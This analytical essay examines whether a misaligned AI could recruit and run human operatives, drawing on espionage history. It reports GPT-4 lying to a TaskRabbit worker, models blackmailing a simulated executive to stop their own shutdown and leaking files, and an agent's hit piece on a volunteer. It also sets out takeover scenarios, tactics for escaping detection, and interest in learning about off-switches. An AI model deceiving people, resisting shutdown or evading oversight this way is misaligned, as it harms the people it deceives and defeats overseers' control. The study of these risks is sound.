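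The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers of *WIRED* offered himself on the site for $5 an hour, but no AI agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. One AI agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. A case officer who pressed a candidate like that would soon lose him. Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that the standard job had become holding a sign in public, often to advertise that an AI had hired someone.

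Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, goes further, saying that an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* showed that the whole story of AI employers was untrue. That claim is too sweeping if the beer delivery happened as reported, but it is reasonable to suspect that people arranged many of the early jobs for publicity. heise online's *Rent a human* also notes that humans write some of the requests.

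Interest in RentAHuman seems to have leveled off, based on the site's own numbers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put sign-ups at 776,000 in July, and the site's homepage listed about 787,000 profiles in early December. The homepage still offers to "give your AI a body", but it now also mentions connecting workers with people who need them.

Some businesses have let AI manage staff more directly. RentAHuman says in its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator that it is working on an "AI-managed laundromat", but doesn't specify how much the AI decides. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its offices during 2025. When an employee told the model about shoplifting, it offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. The pay was below California's minimum wage, and the model had no authority to hire anyone.

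Someone could use a harmless-looking marketplace for a harmful purpose by splitting the work into small tasks. JURIST describes a hypothetical AI agent that learns a person's daily routine by paying several strangers to report one ordinary fact each. None of the workers would know what the others were doing or why. This is compartmentalization without the slow work of setting up cells and cut-outs. Screening each listing separately would not catch it, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for filters that check combinations of tasks. JURIST gives no example of anyone doing this, and says it is unclear who would be liable.

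Mulligan describes how a security service could use AI in a similar way against spies. The AI might notice a piece of litter that could be a dead drop and pay somebody nearby a small fee to look at it.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story of an AI getting help from a stranger comes from testing before GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes one exchange in which the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

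The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was talking to a robot. The researchers had the model write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle, which made him an unwitting operative for a few minutes.

The model did less by itself than the story suggests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later pointed out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The model does seem to have come up with the lie itself. OpenAI also reported that the model was ineffective at the larger task of copying itself and gathering resources. The test showed that a model would deceive a worker to finish a task, and that one worker believed the lie.

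### Blackmail in an imaginary company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of whether AI models would use coercion. Each model acted as an AI agent in a simulated company, with access to the company's email. In the main experiment, the model had instructions to promote American competitiveness. It then read emails saying that the company was changing its strategy and that an executive named Kyle planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

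The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Many sent Kyle a message threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions forbidding this kind of behavior made it much less common but did not eliminate it.

In a second experiment, the models had the chance to leak confidential documents to a competitor whose goals matched their own, and all of them did so at least some of the time. Here the AI resembled a source more than a case officer. In Herbig's terms, its motive would be divided loyalties.

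One objection is that the researchers' scenario left the model only one way out. The model didn't even have to search for Kyle's secret, which was in its inbox next to the threat. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) gave models another option, a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate across ten models fell from about 39% to about 1%. This suggests that the lack of alternatives explains much of the original result, though a real AI agent could also lack a good alternative.

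The models may also have detected that the situation was staged. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55% of runs when it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This difference makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as playing along with an obvious test. But a model's written statements about its situation are uncertain evidence of how it processed that situation, and the researchers did not control which runs fell into each group.

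In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They call for clearer hypotheses and better control conditions. *Agentic Misalignment* did include some controls, and the models behaved very differently when nobody threatened to replace them and their goals did not conflict with the company's. The criticism applies more strongly to the TaskRabbit story, which is a single conversation.

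Newer models do better on this test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone during the test. But the scenario is now famous, and a model that recognizes it may behave better in the test than elsewhere.

Even with a 96% blackmail rate, the experiment tested only a small part of what a handler does. The model only had to get Kyle to cancel one action that afternoon. It did not have to keep him obedient for months, as the KGB did with John Vassall, or check whether he was deceiving it. A real executive could have cancelled the shutdown, told his wife about the affair that evening and switched the model off the next day.

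### What has happened outside the tests?

Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that they knew of no real case of the behavior they had seen in their experiments. In a milder incident in February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, popular free software for drawing graphs, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives, which Shambaugh described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack, but the denial is difficult to verify. If it is true, the agent put public pressure on a real person on its own initiative. It did not recruit anybody, and Shambaugh did not give in.

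AI agents have also found human helpers openly. In June 2025, several agents in a public experiment called AI Village, where people had given them the goal of holding an event, organized a story reading in a San Francisco park. A volunteer agreed to host it because the agents could not be there, and 23 people attended. Everybody knew that AIs were behind the event. Curiosity about AI was probably a large part of the attraction, and a covert recruiter could not use that curiosity.

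RentAHuman provides the most ambiguous cases. Mehta and Deshkumar list AI agents with misaligned goals as a threat they had "partially observed". One account, called Cursor Agent after a programming tool, posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without its user's knowledge. Another posted a request for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. A third offered $90 for a robot shell design, with the explanation "I need a body." Any of these accounts could have been run by an AI acting without permission, an AI following orders or a person having fun, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a human.

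An AI could have covertly hired someone for a short job without anyone recognizing it, because the worker and the website's operators might not have known who the client was. A network that lasted for months would be harder to overlook, because it would need repeated payments and instructions, and some members would probably complain about pay, get caught or start asking questions.

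## Could an AI recruit and run its own operatives?

The idea that a misaligned AI would use people to act in the physical world is older than today's AI agents. In an early scenario, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could act only through the internet. It designs molecules, orders them by email from commercial laboratories and then needs one person to mix the contents of the vials, who could be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". The mixture forms a crude microscopic machine that builds better ones, after which the AI no longer needs human help. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes the scenario in an appeal for others like it on behalf of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded.

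People have a larger role in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the AI company Anthropic. He imagines AIs recruiting human allies to rent servers and acquire property for them. The argument for a covert network has four premises, though neither writer lists them in this way:

- A misaligned AI would need people to do physical work.
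- It could get them to do it from a distance, by paying, deceiving or threatening them.
- It could check their work and combine many separate tasks into something larger.
- By the time anybody exposed the network, it would be too late to stop the AI.

The argument also assumes that an AI would want power. The Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers find it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. The history of espionage is relevant to the argument's other premises, but it can't show whether an AI would want power.

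### Would an AI need people?

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs try to set up a "headquarters" where nobody can switch them off. If human allies own the site, the authorities may find it very hard to tell that an AI is behind it. Without allies, he suggests, an AI could rent servers by posing as a customer, since customers don't have to show up in person, or it could secretly use the servers of the company that runs it. It might also control robots or military drones.

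Other scenarios leave out recruitment. In one reply to MIRI's appeal, the AI broke into computers and operated factory robots. In another, it grew rich through a legal business. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reviewed, predicts that a superintelligent AI would favor tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, because small things can build and experiment faster. The AI would then need people only at the beginning, if at all, as in Yudkowsky's early scenario.

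Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks a single AI scheming against a world of humans is possible but not the most likely danger. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes a world where AI systems already run factories, data centers, most trading and much of law enforcement. These systems don't need to recruit secret helpers. An AI that runs a warehouse can give the staff instructions through the software they already use, and the staff have no reason to think they are operatives.

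Christiano's recent warnings are among the most alarming from a senior researcher. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. But his main worry for the very short term, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that AI systems are taking over AI development, which could happen inside a company without an AI recruiting anyone.

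An AI needs people most if it has escaped from its developer or is hiding from it. Karnofsky also describes this case, in a world that has deliberately built few powerful AIs. One of them breaks into enough servers to run some copies, finds a few human allies and starts making money. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting computers to trade on the markets. Covert recruitment would therefore matter most while an AI was capable enough to manage people but they had not yet openly given it much power.

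### Could it get enough help before anyone stopped it?

The best-supported premise is that people will help from a distance. Strangers have burned warehouses for a Telegram account, and researchers in Latin America worked for Russians, apparently without suspecting that Russians were involved. Yudkowsky's scenario requires only one such person. Karnofsky adds a kind of offer that no intelligence service has made, a sincere promise that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. A candidate couldn't check this promise or enforce it in court.

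It seems less plausible that an AI could check the work and fit it together. A photograph can show that a package reached a doorstep, but it can't easily show that somebody followed a laboratory procedure correctly. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former company commander once responsible for about $400 million worth of military equipment, considers several ways an AI might gain military power, including persuading enough people to manufacture weapons for it. He thinks that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but that the whole chain of necessary events is improbable.

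A plan with five steps, each 60% likely to work, succeeds only about 8% of the time. MIRI's essay points out that an AI could prepare many plans at once and would need only one to succeed. If it made ten attempts with an 8% chance each, at least one would succeed more than half the time. Neither calculation is reliable, because both assume independence. An AI that can manage the first step may well manage the others, so Steckler's chain could succeed more often than the first calculation suggests. Plans that involve people aren't independent either, because the first helper who goes to the police makes all the other plans harder.

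This is why the timing of exposure matters. MIRI expects a superintelligent AI to be "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively, and adds that people could recognize that an AI is dangerous and still lack the will to shut it down. Karnofsky expects some warning signs. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

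Steckler thinks building the necessary robots and weapons would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert. Christiano gives another reason to doubt that one AI could stay hidden, which is that in a world full of AIs, others would oppose a misbehaving system or report it to people. He worries about the moment when many systems conclude that the rest are about to misbehave too. A lone AI that has to recruit people is therefore the most exposed to opposition or reporting by other AIs, while a large coalition of AIs might hardly need recruits.

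The Aldrich Ames case gives some support to the pessimists, since the evidence against him sat in the files for years. But Ames only had to fool a few offices that trusted him. An AI hiring people across several countries would have to avoid attention from banks, websites, police forces and its own recruits.

### How would an AI compare with an intelligence service?

An AI would have some advantages in spotting candidates. It could read what people write online in dozens of languages and search the profiles on hiring sites. But an intelligence service also has intercepted messages, government files and, most importantly, walk-ins, who volunteer to spy. More than half of the American spies in Herbig's study volunteered, and people can't volunteer to work for an AI they have never heard of. A misaligned AI that became known might attract some sympathizers, though. Cold Takes answers the common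 objection that it might be fine, or even good, if AIs defeated us. Anyone who sincerely believed this could spy for an AI out of ideology.

An AI assessing candidates can ask thousands of people the same careful questions and remember every answer, but it can't go and look at them. Mulligan suggests that intelligence services use AI-controlled drones to check cheaply whether a source works and lives as he claims. A misaligned AI could try this only if it had a drone and somebody to maintain it. It could instead pay one recruit to watch another, but that would create a link between the two. Either way, it would face the tradecraft paradox, since each check might alert someone.

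False volunteers would be a serious problem. Privet Bot's recruiter failed to notice that his Estonian applicant was a group of journalists. An AI might do better, but the police could also use AI to create hundreds of fake applicants with consistent life stories. The recruiting AI would waste effort on people who didn't exist, and each conversation would give investigators more evidence of how it worked.

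Development is the stage of recruitment that suits an AI best. A case officer can befriend only a few candidates at once, gets tired and eventually changes posts. An AI could keep up a great many friendships and adapt its persona to each person. It could also invent the other people a deception requires, while the Stasi needed a real person to play the priest. One reply to MIRI's appeal imagined an AI making up whole communities to vouch for it. The invented members could not defect, but they also could not appear in person.

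Mulligan cites research showing that the best AI models already rival people at persuasion in specific, bounded settings. This is only partial evidence that an AI could recruit operatives, because a friendship that leads to treason is not a bounded setting. Mulligan doesn't think AI writing will always be recognizable, so he rejects the argument that polished messages could make people more suspicious if AI writing always sounds slightly inhuman and the public turns against AI. He is probably right about short messages, but someone who has been deceived once may start asking every new online friend to meet in person.

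When an intelligence officer asks a candidate to spy, a refusal can end the officer's posting. An AI would lose only an account, which it could replace, and it could not be expelled, arrested or bribed. But an AI that admitted to being an AI would have no reputation like the KGB's, which helped Robert Hanssen decide that he could deal with Moscow. It would probably have to rely on someone else's reputation by claiming to represent a government, a company or a cause. As in any false-flag recruitment, every later request would then have to fit that story.

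An AI's abundance of labor could help most with handling. MI5 sometimes needed half a dozen people to look after one captured parachutist. Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Even a tiny fraction of these copies could give every operative a full-time handler, a second copy to look for lies and a third to plan the next task. An AI hiding on a few stolen servers could run far fewer copies. Copies of one AI might also share blind spots, so a second copy's opinion would be less useful than a skeptical colleague's.

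The AI would also have much less to offer an operative in trouble. It has no embassy where an operative could take shelter and no country to escape to. Governments have swapped captured spies, as Britain did to free Greville Wynne, but an AI has no prisoners to trade. If it offered a government something else, it would reveal that it existed. An operative who thought about this would want more money in advance, or would agree only to work that seemed safe.

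An AI would also have to do almost everything through systems that belong to others. A case officer can carry cash to a park, but an AI needs accounts to send messages and make payments, and a computer to run on. The companies that provide these keep records and can cut off access. The AI could steal accounts or use a recruit's, but the victims of theft may complain. A Russian recruiter who loses a Telegram account is still in Russia and can carry on, whereas an AI that loses its computers and has no copies elsewhere can no longer operate.

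Handovers are easier for an AI than for an intelligence service. The AI can give a new copy the full history of a relationship and continue under the same name, so the source never has to get used to another officer. If the developer retires the model, though, its successor may not share its aims and could report what it finds. The AI can end a relationship by no longer writing, but an abandoned operative can still talk, and the AI can't count on having a colleague in the same city who would hear about it.

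### How many people could it approach?

The ability to hold thousands of conversations is less useful if one of them ends at a police station. Suppose each person approached has a probability *r* of making a report that somebody acts on, and that these reports are independent of each other. After *n* approaches, the chance that there has been no such report is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

If *r* is 0.5%, the AI has a 61% chance of making 100 approaches without such a report, and a 0.7% chance of making 1,000 without one. The table shows how these chances change when people are less likely to report it.

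| Chance of a report that somebody acts on | No such report after 100 approaches | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.005% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it surely depends on the request. People have an obvious reason to call the police if a stranger asks them to burn down a building, but not if a stranger pays them to collect a parcel, and the police are unlikely to investigate a call about a parcel. By using unwitting operatives, an AI might cut *r* to a tenth or a hundredth. In the table, each tenfold cut lets the AI approach about ten times as many people at the same risk, though it can then ask only for things that seem innocent.

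The number of approaches depends in turn on how many people say yes. To find ten operatives when one person in ten agrees, an AI has to approach about 100 people. If only one in 50 agrees, it has to approach about 500. If each person approached has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, that increase cuts the AI's chance of avoiding any report from 61% to 8%. Careful assessment of candidates therefore matters a great deal, even when messages cost almost nothing to write. Russia's recruiters can do without it because they don't much mind if someone they approach goes to the police.

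The risk continues after recruitment. Ten operatives who each do one task a month will do 120 in a year. If each task has a 1% chance of exposing the operative, the group has only about a 30% chance of getting through the year with nobody exposed. Anyone who keeps a network running has to accept losing people, so the main concern is how much each loss reveals.

With 1,000 approaches and an *r* of 0.5%, there would be five reports on average. If each report leads only to one abandoned account, the AI loses five contacts out of 1,000 and can carry on. But if each report has a 10% chance of leading investigators to the records that connect the whole network, as in the earlier example of software at the center of a star, the network has a 61% chance of surviving all 1,000 approaches. If each report has a 50% chance of leading to those records, the network's chance of survival falls to 8%.

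Comparing reports can also make them more informative. Two odd job offers from the same payment account suggest a common employer, even though one such offer means little by itself. The chance of at least two reports that somebody acts on is only about 9% after 100 approaches, but 96% after 1,000. Hiring sites, banks and AI companies therefore have a good reason to share what they learn, though they would have to do so without treating everyone who posts a strange job as a criminal.

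The assumption that reports are independent is the weakest part of these calculations. An AI could learn from a refusal and word its next message better, but investigators could learn faster, because a company that identifies one conversation can search its logs for all the others. A single report might therefore expose a thousand people. If the company published a warning, *r* would rise for everybody the AI had not yet approached.

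### What could it get people to do?

An AI could most plausibly hire people for innocuous errands, such as photographing a building, accepting a delivery or signing for a rented room. The workers might never wonder who wanted the errand done. The nearest match in the espionage record is the Social Research Center, whose staff did honest research for a hidden client. But people ran that center, and they wanted articles, which they could read and judge for themselves. Physical errands are harder to check, and workers had filled few of the places on RentAHuman.

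A collection of errands also falls well short of what Karnofsky describes. One stranger might sign a lease and another might plug in a computer, but a site full of servers needs somebody to replace broken parts, pay the bills and talk to the landlord. That person will be there every week and start to ask questions. The AI would have to give them a convincing cover story, such as being the remote owner of a small technology company. Everything in that story might be true except the implication that the owner is human.

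One-off crimes come next, and Russia's use of disposable agents is a close model for them. An AI could write the messages that Privet Bot sent to Dylan Earl. It could also be more patient with him than Privet Bot was, and perhaps stop him from going ahead with the fire too soon.

But Russia can gain from a fire that frightens the public even after the police have caught everyone who set it. A misaligned AI trying to stay hidden would gain nothing from that fear, and each fire would lead detectives to search its recruits' phones. More serious crimes also tend to be harder to carry out than arson. Somebody had to build the bomb that killed Igor Kirillov and get it to Moscow, and an AI would also have to find someone who could do this.

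Keeping a source with long-term access to secrets would be harder for an AI. The closest precedent is Hanssen, who never met his handlers. But he volunteered to the KGB, which could check his first letter against what Ames had already told it. An AI would usually have to win over someone who had not volunteered, and would have no second source like Ames to confirm what that person told it.

The most likely targets would be people who work on AI. Mulligan thinks human sources will remain the only way to learn certain things, including whether "off-switches" for AI systems exist and how they work. Developers would hide these switches from the AIs they are meant to stop. Mulligan has American case officers in mind, but a misaligned AI would have an even stronger reason to want this information, enough to spend years befriending an engineer who looked after such a switch.

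Recruiting an engineer to pass on files may be the most worrying parallel between espionage and AI. The engineer might believe they were helping a journalist, a safety campaigner or a foreign government, and would only have to transfer a file. The AI could work on one person for months, which would keep the number of approaches low. The engineer's employer could use other AI systems to watch for unusual access to files, a defense the CIA lacked with Aldrich Ames, but it would still have to decide what to do about the many innocent employees those systems flagged.

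Coordinated action by many people is the least plausible use an AI could make of operatives. Members of the Red Orchestra and other wartime networks mostly knew which side they were on and were ready to die for it. Even so, they repeatedly had to break their own rules about keeping members' work separate to get anything done. An AI's recruits who believed they were working for different employers could not easily help each other when a plan went wrong. They might also stop once they saw what their combined work was for.

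The difficulty grows with the size of the force an AI would have to match. Steckler points out that the US military has more than two million troops, and that most of its equipment is physically guarded, disconnected from the internet and unusable without people to operate it. He says that even with complete control of the internet and the power grid, AI agents could have disabled virtually none of his own company's equipment. To match such a force by secretly recruiting individuals, an AI would have to approach far more people than the figures in the table allow.

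Large organizations get thousands of people to work toward ends those people don't fully understand, but they do it openly, as employers and governments. An AI might gain the same power by running a company well, or because a government had come to depend on it. The espionage record is of little use for understanding that danger. Histories of companies and coups would be more useful, as would Christiano's question of whether AI systems meant to watch each other would actually do it.

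### Could people use the same methods against an AI?

Mulligan thinks old espionage methods could also help people respond to a loss-of-control incident, in which powerful AI systems are no longer under anyone's control. He expects AI to have compromised the responders' phones and email, but they could still coordinate by meeting face to face or leaving written messages in dead drops. People seldom communicate this way today because they have better options, which he notes might not be available in such an incident.

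He gives the suggestion only a few sentences in his article, but it makes sense. An AI can't intercept or imitate a whispered conversation between two people who know each other. A group that had agreed beforehand where to meet and whom to trust could start work without sending any electronic messages. This might be useful for staff at a data center or power station, who would have to act together and already know each other by sight.

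It would work much less well for a whole country. One misplaced package can cause weeks of delay, and an AI could do a great deal in that time. Few people know how to use a dead drop, and those who tried to learn in an emergency would make mistakes. Mulligan's own account of surveillance also weakens his case, because an AI that controlled the street cameras could see who met whom even if it couldn't hear what they said. Meeting in person would be safest where there were no cameras, or where so many people were meeting for ordinary reasons that a few more wouldn't stand out.

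People at the meeting could be confident that the others there were human, but not that they were all working for humans, because an AI that had already recruited operatives could send one.
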